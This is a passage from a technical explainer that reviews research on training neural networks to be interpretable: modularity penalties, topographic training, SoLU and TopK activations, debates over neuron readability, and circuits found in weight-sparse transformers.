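The trained network split into two parallel parts, one for each output. Here the structure does reveal something about the function, because a module with no path from x₂ cannot use x₂. But the split only looks complete, because the team drew each connection with a thickness proportional to its weight, which makes the weakest connections invisible. Guaranteeing that a module cannot use an input would require deleting those weak connections and checking that the outputs barely change.

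In a third formula, the square root of a sum of two squares, the only active neuron in one layer closely tracked the sum inside the root, which is direct evidence about what a neuron computes. The error on this formula rose about elevenfold from a tiny initial value. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. All experiments ran on a laptop-class processor in two hours or less.

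The most revealing result came from modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. The trained network had three neat branches, which Liu and colleagues removed one at a time. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the branch. They concluded that the three modules work together, much like voters. Three reliable voters could lose one and still have a majority, so each branch presumably supplies partial evidence that the network has to add up. The ablation was needed to find this, because a reader of the wiring diagram might reasonably guess that each branch handled a different part of the problem.

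### Two digits and a narrow channel

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, test the link between structure and function directly. They fix the number of connections between two modules in advance, rather than using a penalty, and then measure how specialised the modules become.

The network receives two handwritten digits. If both are odd or both are even, it must output one of them, and otherwise it must output the other. It consists of two recurrent sub-networks, each of which feeds its activations back into itself over several time steps. In the main experiment, each sub-network receives only one of the digits. The task is well suited to a division of labour, because an efficient solution is for each sub-network to recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

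Each sub-network has n neurons and all n² possible internal connections. The designers keep a share p of the n² possible connections in each direction between the two. The share of all connections that are internal is then

2n² ÷ (2n² + 2pn²) = 1 ÷ (1 + p)

If the same connections joined neurons at random, about half would be internal. The standard measure of structural modularity, Q, subtracts that half:

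Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every cross-connection is present and 0.5 when none are. A network that keeps 10 per cent of its cross-connections has a Q of 0.41, and researchers would normally call it very modular.

Béna and Goodman measure specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing.** They freeze the trained network and train a separate classifier to identify each digit from one sub-network's activations. A specialised sub-network should reveal its own digit and not the other.
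- **Ablation.** They train one classifier on the activations of both sub-networks, remove one sub-network, and see how much worse the classifier becomes at identifying each digit.
- **Correlation.** They hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and check how similar the sub-network's activations remain. If they hardly change, the sub-network is mostly responding to the fixed digit.

With 25 neurons in each sub-network, all three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. An earlier version of the paper, first posted in 2021, also concluded that structural modularity does not guarantee specialisation except at extreme levels.

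This is less surprising given the number of connections. With 25 neurons on each side, 10 per cent of the cross-connections is about 62 in each direction, far more than the sub-networks need to exchange one bit. The spare connections can also carry the identity of the digit. This is similar to leakage in a concept bottleneck model, where a unit can pass on more information than its label implies. The task loss does not discourage the extra information, and networks with more cross-connections were more accurate.

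Béna and Goodman also found that sub-networks specialised more when neurons or connections were scarce. When both sub-networks could see both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on making each sub-network too small to recognise both digits by itself. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because knowing one was then usually enough to know the other.

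How specialised a module is can also depend on when it is measured. In one version of the network, the modules were specialised until they began to communicate, and with many cross-connections the specialisation collapsed at once. In the version where each sub-network had its own output, one sub-network often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. This counts as low specialisation on the three measures because the deciding sub-network has information about both digits, although one could call it a division of labour.

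These results come from tiny networks and a single kind of task, so specialisation may appear at a different Q in other networks. Even there, a high Q is not by itself evidence that the modules do separate jobs. The theoretical paper *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* likewise notes that designers can guarantee a modular architecture but not that its modules will specialise.

### Clusters in image and language models

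Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler penalty that is cheap enough for larger models. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four equal clusters, chosen arbitrarily, and calculate

clusterability = sum of squared weights within clusters ÷ sum of all squared weights

Clusterability is about 0.25 for arbitrary clusters in an ordinary layer and 1 for completely separate ones. Training minimises the task loss minus clusterability multiplied by a weight, λ. A one-layer transformer trained this way on modular addition solved the task perfectly with every component fully clustered, which is more separation than Filan and colleagues achieved. Its internal representation of the numbers was very similar to the one researchers had found in ordinary transformers, so it appeared to use the same algorithm.

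The team first published this work as *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, in which the clusters appeared to specialise. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they switched off all the clusters but one to see what that cluster could do alone, then switched off only that cluster to see whether the model needed it. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. In the ordinary version of a language model, about 30 per cent of examples depended on all four clusters, compared with about 1 per cent in the clustered version.

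The revised paper, which has a more neutral title, withdraws that conclusion. The clusters in the image classifier specialise, but so do those in an ordinary classifier. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster usually can't handle an example alone, whether or not the model was trained with the penalty. In Gemma, a language model that the team trained further on chemistry problems, the clusters hardly specialise with or without it. Golechha has also withdrawn a predecessor to this work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024).

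In any trained classifier divided into four parts, some parts will matter more for trucks than others, so the truck cluster may not be a result of the penalty. Switching clusters on and off measures what each one does, but only a comparison with the ordinary model can show whether the penalty made a difference.

It isn't surprising that the penalty failed to divide the work in the language models, because it applied to the matrices leading into and out of each MLP but not to the attention modules, which can mix information from all four clusters between one MLP and the next. Béna and Goodman also found specialisation hardest to produce when the modules shared their inputs.

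The revised paper still claims that clustered models have smaller circuits. In the first version, the team pruned the CIFAR-10 classifiers to find the parameters needed for each type of object. The ordinary model's circuits had 33 to 90 per cent more parameters than the clustered model's, and 61 per cent more on average. On handwritten digits, the difference ranged from 8 to 68 per cent. Smaller circuits are useful because they give a person less to examine. But with four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible connections in a layer run between clusters, and the penalty drives those towards zero. Some of the reduction may therefore come from having fewer useful connections. A comparison with an equally sparse model trained without clusters would show how much.

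### Modules that steer an agent

Modules can do separate jobs when the task divides in the same way as the wiring. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applies a version of Liu and colleagues' method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The agents moved around small grids, looking for a goal or the right key. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and received the positions of nearby objects as coordinates.

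Their penalty on each connection grows with log(1 + length × weight). At a length of 1, two weights of 1 add 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, while a single weight of 2 adds log 3, or about 1.10. An ordinary sum of weights would penalise both equally, so the logarithm does more to concentrate weight in a few connections.

As the penalty grew, separate modules formed for horizontal and vertical movement, and another formed for depth in the three-dimensional grid. Soligo and colleagues grouped the neurons once by wiring and once by function, measured by how closely their activations rose and fell together, and adjusted the modules to make the two groupings agree better. They also report that they confirmed what the modules did by changing selected weights in a trained network.

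In the grids with moving obstacles, the strongest penalties made the modules fully independent, but the networks increasingly relied on the position of the goal instead of the obstacles, and the agents became somewhat less successful. This makes sense because an obstacle one column to the right is in the way only if it is also in the agent's row, so avoiding it takes both coordinates. Two modules that never exchange information can steer towards a goal but cannot properly check whether an obstacle is in the way. The penalty made the network easier to read partly by making it compute something simpler. Where both modules needed the same information about which key to fetch, they continued to share it even under the strongest penalty.

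The agreement between wiring and activity is useful evidence, but neurons can be active together without doing the same job. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) proposes a stricter check for groups of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention layers. The check removes a whole group and compares the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. The group passes only if removing it makes the model worse, and by more than chance would explain. The same check would work for modules produced by a modularity penalty.

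### Neighbouring units in an image model

Topographic training borrows a different feature of the brain, in which neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arrange the units in each attention module of an image transformer on a grid and add this penalty:

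α × sum over neighbouring pairs of (squared difference between their weights)

The penalty pushes neighbours towards similar weights. The team trained nine models to recognise 100 kinds of object, with three models at each penalty strength (α = 0, 0.1 and 1).

They measured function by patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. For each class, such as dogs, they found the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied those units' values from a run on a picture of a dog into a run on a picture of something else, and recorded how much the model's score for "dog" changed. Then they did the same with 16 random units and divided the first change by the second. Across 20 classes, the average ratio was 1.68 without the topographic penalty and rose to 2.27 and then 2.79 as the penalty was strengthened, so the most activated units gained influence over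 the answer relative to random ones.

The individual units did not become easier to read. The team scored each one from 0, for equal activation by all classes, to 1, for activation by a single class. The average was 0.234 with no penalty and 0.236 with the strongest one. This measure might give a low score to a readable unit that responds to something found in many classes, such as fur, but it shows no general improvement.

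The influential sets that Ranka and colleagues call "topographic clusters" are only slightly clustered. The researchers chose the 16 units by activation, without regard to position. Under the strongest penalty, those units were on average 9.95 grid steps apart, compared with 10.60 in the ordinary model and 10.62 for units picked at random. That is only about 6 per cent closer, so a person looking at the grid would not see a compact module for dogs. The experiment also doesn't show that the 16 units do a separate job, because they might affect the score for "wolf" just as much.

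A third result is harder to interpret. For each model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of features. The strongest penalty reduced the average number of active features by 11 per cent, from 1,274 to 1,134. But that model was also less accurate, at 59.6 instead of 61.2 per cent, and differences in accuracy accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in that number across the nine models. The paper also says the autoencoder uses 32 active features out of 2,048, which is hard to reconcile with averages above 1,100.

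### Penalising shared information

If structure is a poor proxy, a designer could penalise something closer to function. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* penalises the mutual information between two groups of neurons in a recurrent network. Although the task required remembering two independent things, the groups specialised only with this penalty. Without it, their neurons responded to mixtures of the two. The groups also separated in function before they separated in wiring, whereas designers who use structural penalties assume the reverse.

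This penalty is a better proxy, but it could allow the same kind of mixture that a disentanglement loss allows. If two quantities are independent Gaussians with equal variance, one group could store their sum and the other their difference.

A neuron's function can also be defined in more than one way, such as by how it responds to inputs or by how it affects outputs. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, compared methods that group neurons by each definition. Methods of the same type usually agreed about which neurons belonged together, but the two types agreed little with each other. A group that looks like a module for recognising wheels when judged by its inputs may therefore not be a module when judged by its effects on outputs.

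## Activation functions that favour one concept per neuron

The topographic image models showed that dividing neurons into groups does not necessarily make any single neuron easier to read. A more direct approach is to change the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The designer chooses a function that weakens any concept the network spreads over several neurons, so training should give more concepts a neuron of their own without an added penalty in the loss.

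### Softmax linear units

An early attempt was the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, built into language models at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Most transformers at the time used a function called GeLU, which multiplies a neuron's sum x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on x. In SoLU, that number depends on every neuron in the layer:

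SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ [ exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ) ]

Softmax gives each neuron a share, and the shares add up to 1. Because softmax uses an exponential, a neuron with a slightly larger sum gets a much larger share. In a layer of four neurons with sums of (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU gives roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so the strong neurons reduce the output of the weak ones almost to zero.

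SoLU also weakens a concept that is spread across many neurons. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a length of 2. In the first, the active neuron gets a 71 per cent share, and the output has a length of about 1.4. In the second, each neuron gets a 25 per cent share, and the output has a length of only 0.5. A network therefore gets a stronger signal from this layer by putting a concept on one neuron.

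SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger SoLU models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues then found that adding a layer normalisation straight after SoLU recovered the loss. With this change, models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

### The blinded test

The team compared repaired SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, and some of the authors judged each one without knowing which model it came from. For each neuron, a judge spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages on which it fired strongly. A neuron passed if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings.

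At the four smaller model sizes, about 35 per cent of the ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons. At the largest size, 33 and 42 per cent passed (20 and 25 neurons), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank, but they suggest that neurons in a larger model may represent subtler concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognise.

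The gain in the smaller models may not come entirely from SoLU. A 16-layer model with the extra layer normalisation but an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model.

The judges saw only passages on which the neuron fired strongly, so they would probably not have noticed if it fired on some phrases about music and ignored others. They also had to decide how much the weaker firings in those passages mattered. One of the three judges was less willing to overlook them and found a gain from about 20 to 60 per cent, while the other two found a gain from about 40 to 60. This could mean the test understates SoLU's benefit. But SoLU shrinks weak activations, so a judge would see fewer of them even if the rest of the network still used them.

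A few neurons passed a stronger test. In a one-layer model, the MLP neurons act almost directly on the output, so the team could compare what made a neuron fire with the tokens it then made more likely. One neuron fired on base64, which encodes data as random-looking strings of letters and digits. It made tokens with a random mix of capital and lowercase letters more likely, and common English words less likely. These two independent observations support the same description, although the team ran such checks on selected examples, not a random sample.

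### How layer normalisation undoes the suppression

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's average from each of its numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation. (The usual version then applies a learned gain and bias, which we can leave out here.) If every number in the vector is ten times smaller, the average and the standard deviation are ten times smaller too, and the result is the same. The denominator of softmax, which we can call S, divides the whole vector by one number, so it cancels out:

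LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x) ÷ S) = LN(x × exp(x))

Two vectors show the effect, one with a concept on a single neuron and one with a fainter concept spread over two:

| Sums | After SoLU | Length | After layer normalisation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

SoLU makes the second vector about one-seventh as long as the first, but layer normalisation then makes them equally long again. The network can therefore keep using the spread-out concept at full strength.

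Some suppression remains, because the factor exp(x) still changes the balance between neurons in the same vector. Suppose both concepts occur together, with the single-neuron concept now on the third neuron, giving sums of (1, 1, 4, 0). The third neuron is 4 times as strong as each of the first two before SoLU and 80 times as strong afterwards. After layer normalisation, the vector is within 0.02 of what it would be if the spread-out concept were absent. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models therefore have two tiers of features, where those on single neurons dominate whenever they are present and those spread over several neurons have a large effect only when no single-neuron feature is active.

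This is a problem for anyone reading the model, because the team interprets activations before the extra layer normalisation. In the table, the strongest activation in the second vector looks ten times weaker than the one in the first (0.37 against 3.79), but the weights that follow receive 1 and 1.73 respectively. Since the denominator S cancels, a model that used x × exp(x) would train in the same way, apart from rounding errors. Dividing by S in the repaired model therefore changes only the numbers that a person sees. It fails the criterion for intrinsic interpretability, which requires that changing a readable part changes the output.

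Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One author sorted about a thousand examples of its activations, from before and after layer normalisation, by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after layer normalisation. The sorting was informal and not blind, so the result may be biased, but it is what one would expect if spread-out features were passing through at low strength.

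The team still considers SoLU an improvement. It let them understand many neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models, including separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. However, they warn that the hidden features may be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at SoLU's activations could wrongly believe they had found every feature.

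They later became more pessimistic about the blinded test as well. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments weakened that hope, at least for models designed to have readable strong activations, and they now call the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments". This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the measure relied on the relation between strong and weak activations, and SoLU changes that relation. Strong activations may still reveal a good deal about a neuron in an ordinary model.

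### Exact zeros

Rescaling can restore a faint signal, but it leaves a zero at zero. *Sparse Transformer*, by Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov and Elena Tutubalina, uses this fact in a small language model whose MLPs compute

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in holds the weights leading into the neurons, and V_out holds the weights leading out. ReLU sets negative sums to zero. TopK then keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons in each, and K is 8, so at most 40 of its 40,960 neurons are active for any token. It was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

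The approach had already worked in language models. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a well-performing model that uses TopK in all but its last two layers and reports that such models need to be only moderately larger than ordinary ones.

Korznikov and colleagues measured readability with an automated test. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly and writes a description. It then uses only that description to sort 20 new examples, 10 on which the neuron fires and 10 on which it does not. The score is the average accuracy over 100 random neurons, so guessing would give 0.5.

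| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse (K = 8) | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal width matters because a wider model can spread its concepts over more neurons. Width seems to help a little, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between the sparse model and the dense model with the same loss. Most of the gain comes from the TopK rule.

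The price is size. The sparse model needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model that matches its loss. The team trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities, and found that the loss was roughly proportional to

M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Very wide and sparse models also waste neurons. At twice the width of the main model, with K still at 8, about 23 per cent of the neurons almost never fired.

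The circuits are also small. For 16 prompts, the team looked for the fewest neurons that would give the model's predicted word at least 95 per cent of its usual probability when all other MLP neurons were set to zero. Fifteen of the prompts reached this level with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median for those 15 was 12 neurons. The 11-neuron circuit for "eat" described earlier is one of these circuits.

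Some of these circuits leave out much of what the model does. For a prompt about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the mirror, 3 neurons were enough to predict "mirror". But when the team removed only those 3, the model still gave "mirror" about 90 per cent of its usual probability, so other neurons can evidently produce the same answer. With 20 neurons per circuit, removing the circuit typically left 12 per cent of the probability, though for "mirror" it left 62 per cent. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain how the attention modules bring the relevant words together.

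### What zeros rule out and what they leave open

In a SoLU layer, thousands of weak activations can together have a large effect. In the Sparse Transformer, an MLP's output for a given token is the sum of at most eight vectors, one for each active neuron. A person can see everything the MLP adds at that point by inspecting these vectors, and no later rescaling can make the inactive neurons contribute.

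An activation function that favours one concept per neuron doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, because no concept could be spread over several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

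They explain why with a toy model. Suppose that a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that each feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

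If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The loss is lower when the neuron has two meanings, so training favours that version. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture cannot make language models fully monosemantic, because language models train on this kind of loss. (The same objection need not apply to a network trained to minimise squared error.)

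The Sparse Transformer's high score doesn't contradict this. With four neurons, the toy model could give each feature its own neuron and reach zero loss, so the pressure to combine features depends on how many neurons there are relative to the concepts in the text. Children's stories contain relatively few concepts, and the Sparse Transformer has many neurons. Its team says the neurons mostly represent simple things such as sentence patterns, characters' states and story conventions. The score doesn't show whether a TopK model of everyday text would have enough neurons to keep its concepts apart.

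Superposition can also continue outside the MLPs. Each layer's 8,192 neurons write their vectors into a residual stream of only 256 numbers. At most 256 vectors can be at right angles to one another in that space, so many of the neurons' outputs must overlap even though the neurons are sparse. Later layers receive the sum of these outputs.

Even within the MLPs, neurons can fire weakly. One of the displayed neurons fires on the punctuation before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". It also fires, at about a tenth of its peak strength, on the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". The automated test gives such cases little weight because it picks active examples in proportion to their strength. It also shares a weakness with SoLU's blinded test. If a neuron fired on only a few of the sentences that mention a surprise, the description "mentions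 of a surprise" could still separate those sentences from ten examples about other things on which the neuron didn't fire. The score of 0.866 is good evidence that the neurons have recognisable themes, but weaker evidence that the descriptions specify exactly when they fire.

### How readable ordinary neurons are

The benefit of SoLU or TopK also depends on how hard ordinary neurons are to read. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they are easier to read than researchers had thought.

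Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced part of the problem to earlier studies of circuits, which had compared learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, with the MLP's output. By that point, the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons together. When the researchers used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, accounted for almost all of its preference for "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and for similar choices. This matched the circuits made of learned features.

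Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Multiplying the activation of one neuron by a suitable factor made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 examples. For Dallas, the automatic method found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. An account based on neurons chosen for their readability is partial at best, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

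In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles with one job each. Another 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

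Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons that start with one concept and extend to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on the cutoff for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these responses as part of one concept is reasonable for some purposes, but SoLU's judges disagreed about the same choice, and a stricter rule would give a lower figure.

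Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. In a version of Llama, one neuron responds both to a password-cracking program and to the fourth Gospel. In each case it makes the token "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. A test like SoLU's, based only on the passages that made neurons fire, could fail this neuron even though it has a single clear function. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

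A neuron's score also depends on which model describes it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI research agents to describe the neurons of another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.6 per cent for the Sparse Transformer. Nobody had trained the Qwen model to be readable. The two tests used different examples and describers, so the results don't show that the Qwen neurons are clearer, but they do suggest that better descriptions might raise the dense models' score of 0.605, which came from the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The sparse model has a real advantage under one describer, but the size of that advantage could change under another. The dense models in that comparison were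 also tiny, and may not represent the large models that people want to understand.

Another experiment with the Sparse Transformer offers some support for the older view that ordinary neurons mix unrelated concepts. The team trained a dense MLP with an eighth as many neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse MLPs. Each dense neuron came to mix roughly 150 of the sparse ones. One combined words for body parts with expressions of time, among other things. However, the dense MLP had to reproduce distinctions that 8,192 neurons had already learned. Cammarata argues that a network trained normally with fewer neurons learns coarser concepts instead, with one neuron for all cars rather than several for different kinds. The experiment therefore shows that compression can make neurons mix unrelated concepts, but not that ordinary training does.

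Even if each neuron is readable, a model's legibility also depends on how many neurons a person has to read. Tigges and colleagues' model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by just 2.9 per cent. The procedure is much like applying a TopK rule after training, and the result suggests that an ordinary model already comes close to the sparsity that designers have tried to impose.

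In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Sparse Transformer never uses more than 40, though only to continue a children's story. Arora and colleagues' circuits suggest that a few hundred neurons can be enough to explain a narrow choice, such as between "is" and "are". But to explain fully how the largest Gemma model processes a single token, a person might have to read hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every one had a clear meaning.

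## Weight-sparse transformers and the small circuits found in them

Knowing what every neuron responds to doesn't show how the neurons work together. In most networks, each neuron is connected to every available input and output. A neuron in the Sparse Transformer has 256 incoming weights and 256 outgoing weights, so tracing a single step can require following hundreds of connections. Weight-sparse training removes nearly all of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero. They then searched each model for the smallest circuit that could perform a simple task.

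The idea comes from superposition. If a dense model, in which nearly every weight is nonzero, is a compressed version of a larger and sparser network, then training might be able to find the larger network directly. Cammarata disputes that dense models are compressed in this way, but limiting the connections could help even if they aren't, because spreading a concept out takes more connections. Ten neurons need ten connections to read a concept stored in one place, but fifty if it is spread over five places.

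### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which the team calls channels.

After every update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and an update leaves them at 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the program keeps 0.9 and −0.4. The optimiser still computes updates for the other two, so the network can keep changing which connections it has. For example, the next update might move the third weight from 0 to 0.5, and that weight would then replace −0.4. The program starts by keeping every weight and gradually lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training.

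This is a hard constraint, so there is no penalty coefficient λ to choose. Shrinking weights also doesn't help meet it, because a weight of 0.001 counts as much toward the limit on nonzero weights as a weight of 5.

The models' activations are also mildly sparse. In most places, the network keeps only the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. Ordinary layer normalisation would undo this sparsity, as it did in the SoLU example, so the team used a version that only rescales the values.

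The model keeps one dense component, a table that scores every possible next token using only the token before it. This means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow one another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but a person can understand each one separately.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing Python code. One task is to choose whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark. Another requires tracking whether a variable holds a string or a set (an unordered collection of items).

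A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention module, or a point where a module reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Many earlier studies used much larger units, treating a whole attention head as one.

The pruning method gives each node a switch, which is the same for every prompt and every position in the text. If the switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The model's weights don't change. The optimiser adjusts only the switches, to minimise

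task loss + c × number of nodes switched on

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. An on-off switch has no slope for the optimiser to follow, so the method runs the model with real switches but computes the updates as if each switch were a smooth dial.

The search returns the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Pruned models are often too confident or not confident enough, so the method also rescales and shifts their final scores. Gao and colleagues say they are unsure whether this adjustment is principled. The search uses 256 pruning runs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task.

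### Sixteen times fewer connections

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had a similar pretraining loss, so the two predicted Python code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The difference was about the same whichever task loss the team chose as the target. When the team removed only the circuit from the sparse model, its performance on the task became much worse.

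The gap in circuit size between sparse and dense models depends partly on what is counted. The team removes nodes but counts edges. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if only 15 matter, while a sparse model might have just those 15. Removing unimportant edges from the dense circuits could therefore narrow the gap, and the team agrees that pruning edges directly would be better. But the measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Drori counted nodes in a replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models.

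At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same led to smaller circuits and better predictions. A wider model has more possible places for its connections, and each neuron has fewer connections. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues report that it is hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable.

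More training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, even with the same limit on nonzero weights. A developer who trained one of these models for longer to make it more useful would probably also make it harder to interpret.

### How a model closes a string

Across the 20 tasks, the average circuit had hundreds or thousands of edges, depending on the model. The best-known circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. It determines which quotation mark should close a string.

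It relies on attention, which uses three kinds of number. The current position in the text has a query, and every position up to it has a key and a value. An attention head multiplies the query by each key, converts the products into shares with a softmax, and adds up the values weighted by those shares.

Two neurons in the first MLP recognise the opening quotation mark and produce two signals at its position. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it attends to the position with the large key and copies the value from there. The model becomes more likely to close the string with a double mark if the copied value is positive, or a single mark if it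 is negative.

Suppose the product of query and key is 8 for the opening mark and 0 for 19 other tokens. The opening mark's share is then

e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + 19) ≈ 0.994

If the opening quotation mark's value is 1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs 0.994 or −0.994. The text inside the string hardly affects the answer.

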